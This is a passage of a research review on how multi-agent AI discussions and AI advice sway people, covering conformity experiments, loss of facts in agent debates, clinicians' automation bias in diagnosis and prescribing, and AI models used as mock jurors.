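Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of agents matters when the content stays the same. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Every group read the same scripted arguments in the same order, divided among the agents. On one topic the agents took the person's side, and on the other they opposed it.

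People who disagreed with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who disagreed with one agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Three agents had more influence than one on opinions about video games, but not on opinions about self-driving cars.

People also rated how much pressure they felt to agree, on a seven-point scale. When the agents opposed them, the average was 2.94 with one agent, 3.85 with three and 3.75 with five. The paper also gives 2.94 for one agent and 3.75 for five when the agents took the person's side, so one pair of figures may be a copying error. A participant with five agents compared them to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Some of this pressure may have come from the agent hosting the chat, since two people complained that it had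 pointed out that the other agents all agreed.

Song and colleagues suggest that some people resisted changing their minds because five opposing agents felt like a threat to their freedom to choose. That is possible, but about 30 people per group is too few to establish that influence stops rising at three agents. The share of people who described some change of opinion in their own written accounts kept rising, from 18% after talking with one opposing agent to 29% with three and 37% with five.

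People who faced more agents were not significantly more likely to say they had relied on the agents' information. Song and colleagues conclude that the agents created pressure without adding credibility, perhaps because people assume that all AI agents draw on the same system. If so, the participants judged the evidence sensibly but still felt the pressure. But the questions were about contested social issues, and people may not have been looking for a correct answer.

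### When there is a right answer

None of the later experiments repeats this design exactly, but several show people treating agreement as evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people in Japan predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would want a second date. They then read predictions from one, three or five AI advisers and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 70% of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

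The size of the panel made little difference to how often people switched to its answer. Whether the panel agreed made a large one, as these averages for panels of three show:

| Prediction | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
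| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Pressure does not seem to explain much of this. Participants' average rating of how pushy the AI felt stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 and did not rise with the number of advisers. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not make people follow them more. In their comments, some people said they felt they had to go along with a majority, while others said the majority seemed more likely to be right.

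In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. This did not always make people more accurate. Among those who first disagreed with the panel about reoffending, 67% ended up right when the panel was unanimous, but only 37% did when one adviser dissented.

People had some reason to follow these panels, because different models agreed more often on cases where they were right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed this link between agreement and accuracy. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from GPT-5.1, which had assessed each car from its photographs, its specifications and both together. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice based on both was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photograph-only and specification-only assessments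 agreed.

Half of the participants saw only the combined advice, and the other half also saw the partial assessments. When the partial assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow correct advice (80.0%, compared with 70.8% for those who didn't see them) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

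Because the advice was usually right, people who saw the agreement still scored 3.8 points higher on those cars. The same shift in behaviour would lower accuracy if the advice were right less than about 58% of the time. The assessments were lines in a single display, and people had no group of agents to please, so they were probably treating agreement as confirmation. They could not have known that it was uninformative here. Telling them might not have been enough, since Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people counted dependent sources as independent confirmation even after a warning.

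### Watching agents come to agree

In a debate, people often see agreement develop over several rounds. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, simulated this with 127 people and three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. In one version, all three agents opposed the person throughout. In another, one agent opposed the person and two supported them. The third started with the same split, but one supporter changed sides in the third of four rounds and the other in the fourth.

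On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. The difference from the version with gradual switching was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, depending on the round. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This fits the idea that people treat agreement as evidence mainly on factual questions. But people with three opponents presumably also read more opposing arguments, a factor Song and colleagues had kept constant, so agreement may not explain the whole effect.

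When agents switched gradually, people's confidence rose later but kept rising, and ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than among people who had faced a single dissenter throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when there is no new information. In the party example, a host who watches C switch back to 8 may count C as a third confirmation, although C has checked nothing new.

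When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordination and instead held on to their original opinion more firmly. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and trusted the lone dissenter more because it seemed independent. This suspicion protects people from empty agreement, but it could also make them reject agents that agree because they are right.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarizes earlier research on robots, which gave mixed results. One version of Asch's experiment found no significant conformity to a group of robots, but another found that people did conform. In a further experiment, watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. If that holds for language models, a person who only reads a debate may be easier to influence than one the agents address directly.

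### Keeping the vote but adopting the terms

Agents can also influence the words people use to describe a problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and the two partners each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the sentences were. People earned more money for closer matches. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

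The share of agents ranged from none to 75%. Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity of everyone's descriptions in the last round, where 1 would mean identical:

| Agents in the group | Final similarity | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | People agree among themselves |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | Stronger agreement, mostly on people's terms |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | Weaker agreement |
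| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | Weaker agreement |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | Strong agreement on the agents' terms |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents reached about the same level of agreement, but on very different descriptions. Typical words included "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" with 18, where comparisons to real things had almost disappeared.

The agents had an advantage because their first descriptions were much more alike than people's. They also changed their descriptions less from round to round. With 8 or more agents, people moved towards the agents' original wording more than the agents moved towards people's. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 8 agents with ones running on a smaller model, whose wording was less consistent, final similarity recovered to 0.73.

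The paper reports that the 8 agents contributed 60.7% of the final words. This figure is adjusted for group size, so 50% would mean that the average agent and the average person contributed equally. At 60.7%, an agent used the final words about one and a half times as often as a person did while those words were first spreading. Since agents made up a third of the group, they accounted for roughly 44% of the early uses.

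After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In general, their ratings were almost half a point lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI. They were more willing when the description was close to what the rest of the group was writing. These tendencies conflict in a group full of agents, because the agents' wording is also the group's wording. With 18 agents, the reluctance to copy a supposed AI disappeared and even reversed, yet people in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with 3 agents.

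Chen and colleagues describe this as resistance that gradually yields to conformity. Their questionnaire can't show such a change because it compares different groups after the game instead of following the same people through it. The group with 18 agents had only six people. The researchers ran just one group at each share of agents, all with the same shape, so some of the differences between groups may be chance. People earned money by matching their partners, so adopting the common wording made sense even if they didn't think it was better.

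Even so, the experiment shows that people can adopt agents' terms without anyone arguing for them. Nobody in the experiment had to make a decision, but in a debate the terms can introduce a mistake. Suppose the agents keep calling the first party venue "the $200 venue" and the second "the $25-a-head venue". A host who adopts these labels can still vote either way, but may divide 200 by 25 and conclude that the venues cost the same for 8 guests, which ignores the cost of food. The first description has anchored the host's judgement before the host considers any answer. Comparing the host's vote with the agents' votes would not reveal this, but asking the host to describe the choice before and after reading the debate might.

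### What a late arrival doesn't see

A person who joins near the end also sees a narrower range of views than the full discussion contained. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, found that agents' discussions contained a much smaller range of positions than people's discussions on social media. They measured the range as entropy, which is zero when everyone takes the same side and highest when a group splits evenly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they were prompted to update their views in light of what others had said, and people on social media were not.

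The loss of facts is better documented. Wan and colleagues gave each agent a side to take and some of the facts about a moral dilemma or a news story. The agents then discussed a yes-or-no question for three rounds. At the start, their messages together contained nearly all the relevant facts. By the last round, 22% to 72% of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the subject and whose messages each agent could read.

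Repeated rewriting explains only part of this. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the important facts when they rewrote their messages three times without reading each other's, compared with 67.8% in a full discussion. The surviving facts were more general than the lost ones. However, the agents had to fit each reply into one paragraph, and longer replies might have preserved more facts.

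In 59% to 76% of cases, the agents' final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, even though the researchers had assigned the agents different sides and facts. Some of the agreement therefore probably reflects the answer the model already favored. Instructing agents to be stubborn maintained more disagreement but did little to preserve the facts, so even a discussion with strong disagreement may have lost much of its evidence.

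By the third round of the party example, the agents' latest messages may contain only 200 ÷ 25. A host who arrives at that point won't see that two of the three agents once answered 10, or why. The software may have kept the earlier messages, but three matching answers give the host little reason to read them.

### When AI participants broadened a conversation

Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) report a result in *AI-human hybrid conversations* that seems to contradict all this. In November 2026, they had 221 students at a US university discuss Thanksgiving memories and traditions in nine online threads. Three threads had only human participants. In the other six, one of four AI agents had a chance to comment after every two human comments. The agents had ordinary display names, but all students knew AI might take part.

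The students' own comments were more varied in the threads with agents. Their average similarity was 0.30 to 0.31, compared with 0.40 in the human-only threads. Students were also much more likely to get a reply when agents took part. Only 21% to 27% received none, compared with 63% in the human-only threads.

In a separate simulation, Chakraborty and colleagues had agents continue 120 Reddit discussions, and the agents' comments were more alike than those of real users. The average similarity was 0.54 for agents, 0.46 when each agent played a different kind of user, and 0.23 for real users. So agents can prompt people to express a wider range of ideas than the agents produce themselves.

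The most obvious difference from the other experiments is that the students did not have to agree on anything. Chen and colleagues paid people to match, and the agents in Wan and colleagues' study had to answer yes or no. A thread about Thanksgiving has no final answer, and each student was the only authority on their own memories, so agreement among agents was hardly evidence that a student was wrong.

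The agents' behaviour may matter too. Without them, most students probably answered the same opening question and left. The agents replied to individual comments, often with questions or stories, which gave students different things to respond to. That would make the comments less alike, but it doesn't mean the ideas were better or that anyone changed their mind. The agents also wrote at most one comment for every two from students. In Chen and colleagues' game, groups with a similar share of agents ended with the most varied descriptions, although there the variety meant the group had failed to agree.

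There were only three threads of each kind, and the students in a thread were reacting to each other, so one unusual conversation could account for much of the difference. If the result holds up, a multi-agent debate would most likely benefit at the beginning, while people and agents are still collecting considerations. Carro and colleagues studied mixed rooms of human and AI judges later in the process, when everyone had to choose between two statements, and discussion did not detectably improve people's accuracy.

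## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

Published figures for how often AI misleads clinicians range from 7% of decisions to well over half, even though clinicians' expertise and accountability should make them harder to mislead than most participants in these experiments. The range is wide partly because researchers count different things. A doctor who is wrong after wrong advice may have followed it or may have made the same mistake alone. The rate can also be a share of all decisions or only of those where the advice was wrong. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one adviser with a finished suggestion, not a discussion between agents that a clinician can join.

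### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference material. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

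Three reviewers, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

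These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the raw gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came entirely from the other three cases, where it would be about 29 points. Doctors offered wrong advice would then have got roughly 62% of those cases right. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors may never have seen the errors.

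The course did not solve the problem, which is discouraging, but the trial doesn't show that training fails. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't estimate the training's effect. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A doctor who misses a diagnosis after reading a wrong recommendation widens the gap if error-free advice would have supplied the answer, even if the doctor would also have missed it alone.

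In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so trained doctors evidently had room to catch more errors. But the errors were planted, and other models could probably recognise them fairly easily. The traffic light might well show green for a mistake that all the models share.

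### Counting switches among pathologists

The doctors in those trials did not record a diagnosis before they could see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI. After a two-week break, they repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

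The AI was a working image-recognition model, so its mistakes were real rather than invented. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers counted automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. A case counted as automation bias if the pathologist's first estimate was right but the AI's prediction and the pathologist's final estimate were both wrong. For example, if the true value is 22%, a pathologist who first says 20%, sees a prediction of 35% and then answers 30% has shown automation bias.

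Clinicians switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one after wrong AI advice in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29 assessments (5%), a correct AI prediction led them to fix a wrong estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found harmful switches in 6% to 11% of cases.

The 7% understates how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Suppose the AI's prediction was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images. Then 140 assessments would have involved wrong advice, and 38 is 27% of 140. The rate would be higher still among assessments where the person's first estimate was right, because only those could change from right to wrong.

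Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, but the estimates became more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because someone who moves from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% has improved without crossing the 25% threshold, while a small move across it can turn a right decision into a wrong one. Whether the AI helped depends on whether the exact percentage matters or only the decision to run the test.

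Everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Nobody estimated twice without AI for comparison. Two attempts at the same image will differ somewhat even without AI, so some of the 67 switches may not have been caused by the AI's advice.

For anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the final estimate from the person's first estimate and the AI's figure:

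final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

If two people start from the same estimate and one sees a prediction 10 points higher than the other sees, that person's final estimate will be 4.4 points higher on average. Giving nearly equal weight to one's own estimate and the prediction can be reasonable, as with the weight of advice. It is more worrying that poor predictions also shifted people's estimates towards them, though less than good ones did.

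The 0.44 may overstate the AI's influence on pathologists' estimates. Even if a pathologist ignored the AI and simply looked at the image again, the new estimate and the AI's prediction would both tend to be high when the image contained many tumour cells. Because the first estimate is an imperfect measure of the true value, the statistical model would attribute part of the new estimate to the AI. A second round without AI would show how large this effect is.

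The countdown led clinicians to give more weight to the AI's prediction (0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own first estimate (0.50, down from 0.57). There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4), but the difference could easily be chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely.

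More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by 0.18 from the lowest band (under five years) to the highest (over 15). Only two participants were in the lowest band, though. People who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

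Pathologists who were confident in their final estimates had relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence while using AI may increase reliance on it, but reliance could instead increase confidence. A pathologist who has moved towards the AI's figure may feel surer because the two estimates now agree.

### Experience and wrong suggestions in breast imaging

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger effects. In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

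| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. The difference in skill showed only when the advice was wrong, so a hospital that looked only at cases with correct advice could not have told its novices from its experts.

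These figures are a poor guide to what happens in hospitals. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and presented them as coming from an AI, so the errors need not resemble those of a real system. No patient depended on the ratings. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these readings with readings done without AI. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore does not measure how much accuracy they lost compared with working alone.

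The AI was also wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists' figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded to them in the same way, accuracy would be about 77%. But people may become suspicious of software that is often wrong and stop checking software that is nearly always right. In practice, clinicians could therefore see far fewer wrong suggestions but be more likely to follow each one.

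Experience gave more protection against wrong advice in a study by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read written reports on 15 invented patients, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that fitted the findings and one with an estimate that differed from the first by 33 to 80 percentage points.

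Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with a fitting estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Among residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all worked in breast imaging, accuracy barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%). These senior residents rated their confidence in the misleading estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

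Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, probably because advice is harder to check against a mammogram than against the written reports. The reports already described the findings, and the misleading estimates conflicted with those descriptions, whereas someone reading a mammogram has to find and interpret the signs first. If this explanation is right, experience protects people mainly when they have something to check the advice against.

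Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired doctors' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

### Problems the software does not flag

All of these were errors of commission, made by following a wrong suggestion. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, also tested for errors of omission, made when the software gives no warning. Their participants were 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student entered prescriptions for nine invented patients, and one medicine on each list would be dangerous for that patient.

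In three of the nine scenarios, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it failed to warn about that medicine and wrongly warned about a safe one. In the remaining three, it did no checking, and the students knew this.

| Warnings | Missed the dangerous prescription | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

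The students could have avoided both kinds of error by checking the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself. They were told to always check it and that alerts were occasionally wrong. Interruptions and longer medication lists made no significant difference.

The students missed more dangerous prescriptions with faulty software than with none, presumably because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the prescription was safe. The false alarm may have contributed by drawing their attention to the wrong medicine. Lyell and colleagues always paired a missing warning with a false alarm, so the effect of a missing warning alone is unknown.

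Imperfect warnings could still be worth having. Compared with no checking, correct ones reduced missed errors by 40.8 percentage points and faulty ones increased them by 28.7 points. If students always responded at these rates, the software would reduce missed errors as long as it caught more than about 41% of all errors. This calculation doesn't count the safe medicines that patients would miss because of false alarms.

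Specialists seem to be vulnerable too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The drop is large, although the study had only ten readers and deliberately included more AI errors than usual.

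In a discussion between agents, an omission may be even harder to notice, because the transcript is full of points the agents did raise. If no agent mentions the food at the first party venue, the host has to think of it unprompted.

### The net effect of right and wrong advice

Experiments with planted errors set the AI's error rate in advance, so they can't show whether clinicians would be better off without it. Trials of working systems can, because the AI makes mistakes at its natural rate. The largest that Sánchez reviews is MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). In a colonoscopy trial with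 685 patients, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

The evidence is less clear when doctors have to diagnose a whole case. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors had either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. Their median reasoning scores were 74% and 76% respectively, an insignificant difference, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Following bad advice can hardly have been the main problem. The doctors must have failed to get good advice from the model or failed to use it, but the trial did not measure which.

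Sánchez suggests that the type of output matters, because a clinician can look again at a spot that screening software marks, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is plausible but untested, and newer results are more encouraging. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, read suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then diagnosed the cases again. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without AI, but reconsidering alone seems unlikely to produce gains that large on rare diseases.

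The advantage over working alone could also grow because clinicians get worse at working alone. Sánchez cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres in which the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres began using AI routinely. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so changes in the patients or the season might explain the fall.

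### Clinicians working with several agents

Only a few studies have had clinicians use a multi-agent system. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of them, the doctor saw live advice from a system in which one agent searched clinical guidelines and another proposed diagnoses. The screen showed an updated list of possible diagnoses, with questions to ask and examinations to perform.

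The agents had separate jobs and did not debate. But they processed the doctor's conversation with the patient as it went on, so the doctor's questions could influence their later suggestions, which could in turn influence the doctor's next question. This is closer to a live discussion than reading one finished recommendation is.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% of those without, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). In the consultations without AI, doctors could not look anything up as they normally can, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

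The study's system also generated suggestions in the unassisted consultations but did not display them, a useful check that most research on automation bias lacks. The doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the doctor could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden.

The second figure suggests that the doctors would often have made the same mistake anyway, so the first doesn't show that they followed wrong advice more than half of the time. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study neither rules out a considerable effect of the advice nor establishes that there was one. The overlap between the doctors' mistakes and the wrong advice also matters for voting, because the gains that Zöller and colleagues found from pooling diagnoses depended on doctors and models making different mistakes.

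The advice seemed to help most on hard cases, with a gain of 43.9 points in the hardest quarter and a loss of 7.7 in the easiest. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as hard if unassisted doctors in the same study had done badly on it. Some of those doctors did badly by chance, which makes the assisted doctors look better by comparison. The reverse happens with easy cases.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests a different arrangement, in which the doctor gets involved after the agents have finished. In Google's g-AMIE system, one agent interviews the patient, a second checks that each reply contains no personal medical advice, and a third writes up the case with a diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. An experienced doctor then reviews the file, edits it if necessary, and either approves the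 message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the doctors approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, sometimes after editing them. Independent doctors then compared the diagnoses before and after the edits. Judging by the reported percentages, the edits improved the diagnosis in four scenarios, made it worse in 13 and made no difference in 43.

In this study, the reviewing doctors' more visible mistake was making good advice worse, rather than following bad advice. They improved drafts more often when there was more to fix. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios when early-career doctors had interviewed the patient and written the notes, compared with 6.7% when g-AMIE had. The reviewers did not know who or what had produced each file, so distrust of AI can't explain the difference. They were using an unfamiliar procedure, and Vedadi and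 colleagues think the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

A high approval rate is weak evidence for or against automation bias, because most of the drafts were good. The important cases are those where the agents had the wrong diagnosis. By an automated rating, g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the 60 scenarios, so reviewers had a wrong one to catch in only about 11.

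Other research on multi-agent diagnosis has mostly left clinicians out. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, describes agents that imitated a hospital team meeting and diagnosed rare diseases more accurately than single models. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) found that councils of models can improve diagnosis in ophthalmology, but left it to future research to test them with doctors in the workflow. In Liu and colleagues' simulated consultations, another agent played the person who intervened.

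It is therefore still unknown whether clinicians would follow a wrong diagnosis more often if it came from a debate. Three agreeing agents might be more persuasive than one, as unanimous panels were in other settings, while open disagreement might prompt the clinician to check the diagnosis. An experiment could test this by showing clinicians the same wrong diagnosis as one model's suggestion, as a unanimous conclusion and as one side of an unfinished debate. It would also need cases without AI advice, to measure how often clinicians make the same mistake on their own.

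## What do experiments with juries and courts show?

Researchers have used AI systems in place of a jury or a judge, and they have given human judges advice from an algorithm. In neither case did people and AI systems deliberate together to reach one verdict, though news reports often miss this distinction. Only joint deliberation would let a person intervene before the agents had finished, and no one seems to have tried it with a jury. The other experiments still give some idea of how AI jurors would behave alongside human ones, and of how far judges follow advice.

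### A mock trial with three AI jurors

The University of North Carolina (UNC) School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial the school held on 24 October 2025 with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The defendant was Henry Justus, a fictional Black 17-year-old. A white 15-year-old testified that another student had demanded money while Justus stood behind with a "menacing" stare. The prosecution argued that this amounted to helping with a robbery. The defence replied that standing nearby and looking intimidating did not prove shared intent.

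ChatGPT first leaned towards conviction because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok was "torn". After several rounds of discussion, ChatGPT decided that the evidence of intent was ambiguous, and all three voted not guilty. Cade says in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* that they took nearly 13 minutes. In the real juvenile case behind the story, a judge convicted the defendant and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the conviction.

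People did almost everything in the trial except deliberate. Law students played the lawyers, the victim and the defendant, without a script. A librarian turned their speech into text and fed it to the models as the trial went on. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the exercise, presided as judge. The models then discussed the case only with one another, so human influence on the verdict ended when the lawyers finished speaking.

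One case can't show which verdict was better, because nobody has an independent record of what the real defendant intended. The evidence also differed, since the models read a transcript of students performing a fictionalised version, while the judge had watched real witnesses. The student prosecutor told Cade that they had paid attention to tone of voice and body language, which a transcript leaves out. Kennedy had been the defence lawyer in the real case, which may have influenced the retelling. The appeal is weaker evidence than it seems, because appeal courts generally ask whether the evidence could support a conviction, not whether they would have convicted.

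The models also deliberated only once. With one juror leaning towards guilt, one against and one undecided, another run might have ended differently. We don't know why ChatGPT changed its position. The argument about intent may have persuaded it, it may have joined the winning side, or it might have reached the same view by rereading the transcript alone.

Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that models had reported confidence scores of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. Kotzen argued that if the scores meant the models were 55% sure of guilt, the verdict should have been not guilty. A human juror could have asked the models what standard of proof they were applying.

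### What AI jurors are like

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of people. *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* reports that the original jurors were 752 university students. Students and models read the same eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. Its 24 versions varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model answered 768 times, with no memory of its earlier answers and no discussion.

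| | Students | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty verdicts | 49% | 21% |
| Average estimate that the defendant was guilty | 59% | 64% |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 22 to 32 points, depending on the version | 3 to 12 points, depending on the model |

The models thought guilt slightly more likely than the students did, but convicted less than half as often. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models required stronger proof, and a rough calculation supports this. If the estimates followed a bell curve, the students convicted when they put the probability of guilt above about 60%, and the models when they put it above about 74%. Both thresholds seem low for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

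The overall conviction rate combines very different rates for different models. The paper's regressions imply that Claude convicted in fewer than 1% of its answers, which means the two OpenAI models convicted in about 31% of theirs. A person who joined such a jury might therefore find the other jurors much more or less likely to convict, depending on which company's models were used.

Courts seat several jurors partly to collect different views, but several copies of one model would supply few, because each model's answers vary little. People's opinions vary more, so a person serving with them would often be the outlier and, as in the experiments on unanimous panels, might mistake the copies' agreement for stronger evidence than it was.

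The models and the students were both harsher on White defendants and on defendants with several accusers. Five accusers raised the models' odds of a guilty verdict about 18-fold. Several accusers can be real evidence, but courts often keep past allegations from juries because they can prejudice jurors. A person who leaned the same way as the models would find that the AI jurors agreed. Delay had little effect on the students, but the models' odds of convicting were 1.6 times as high after a 5-year delay as after 35 years. A person could help here by explaining why victims may wait.

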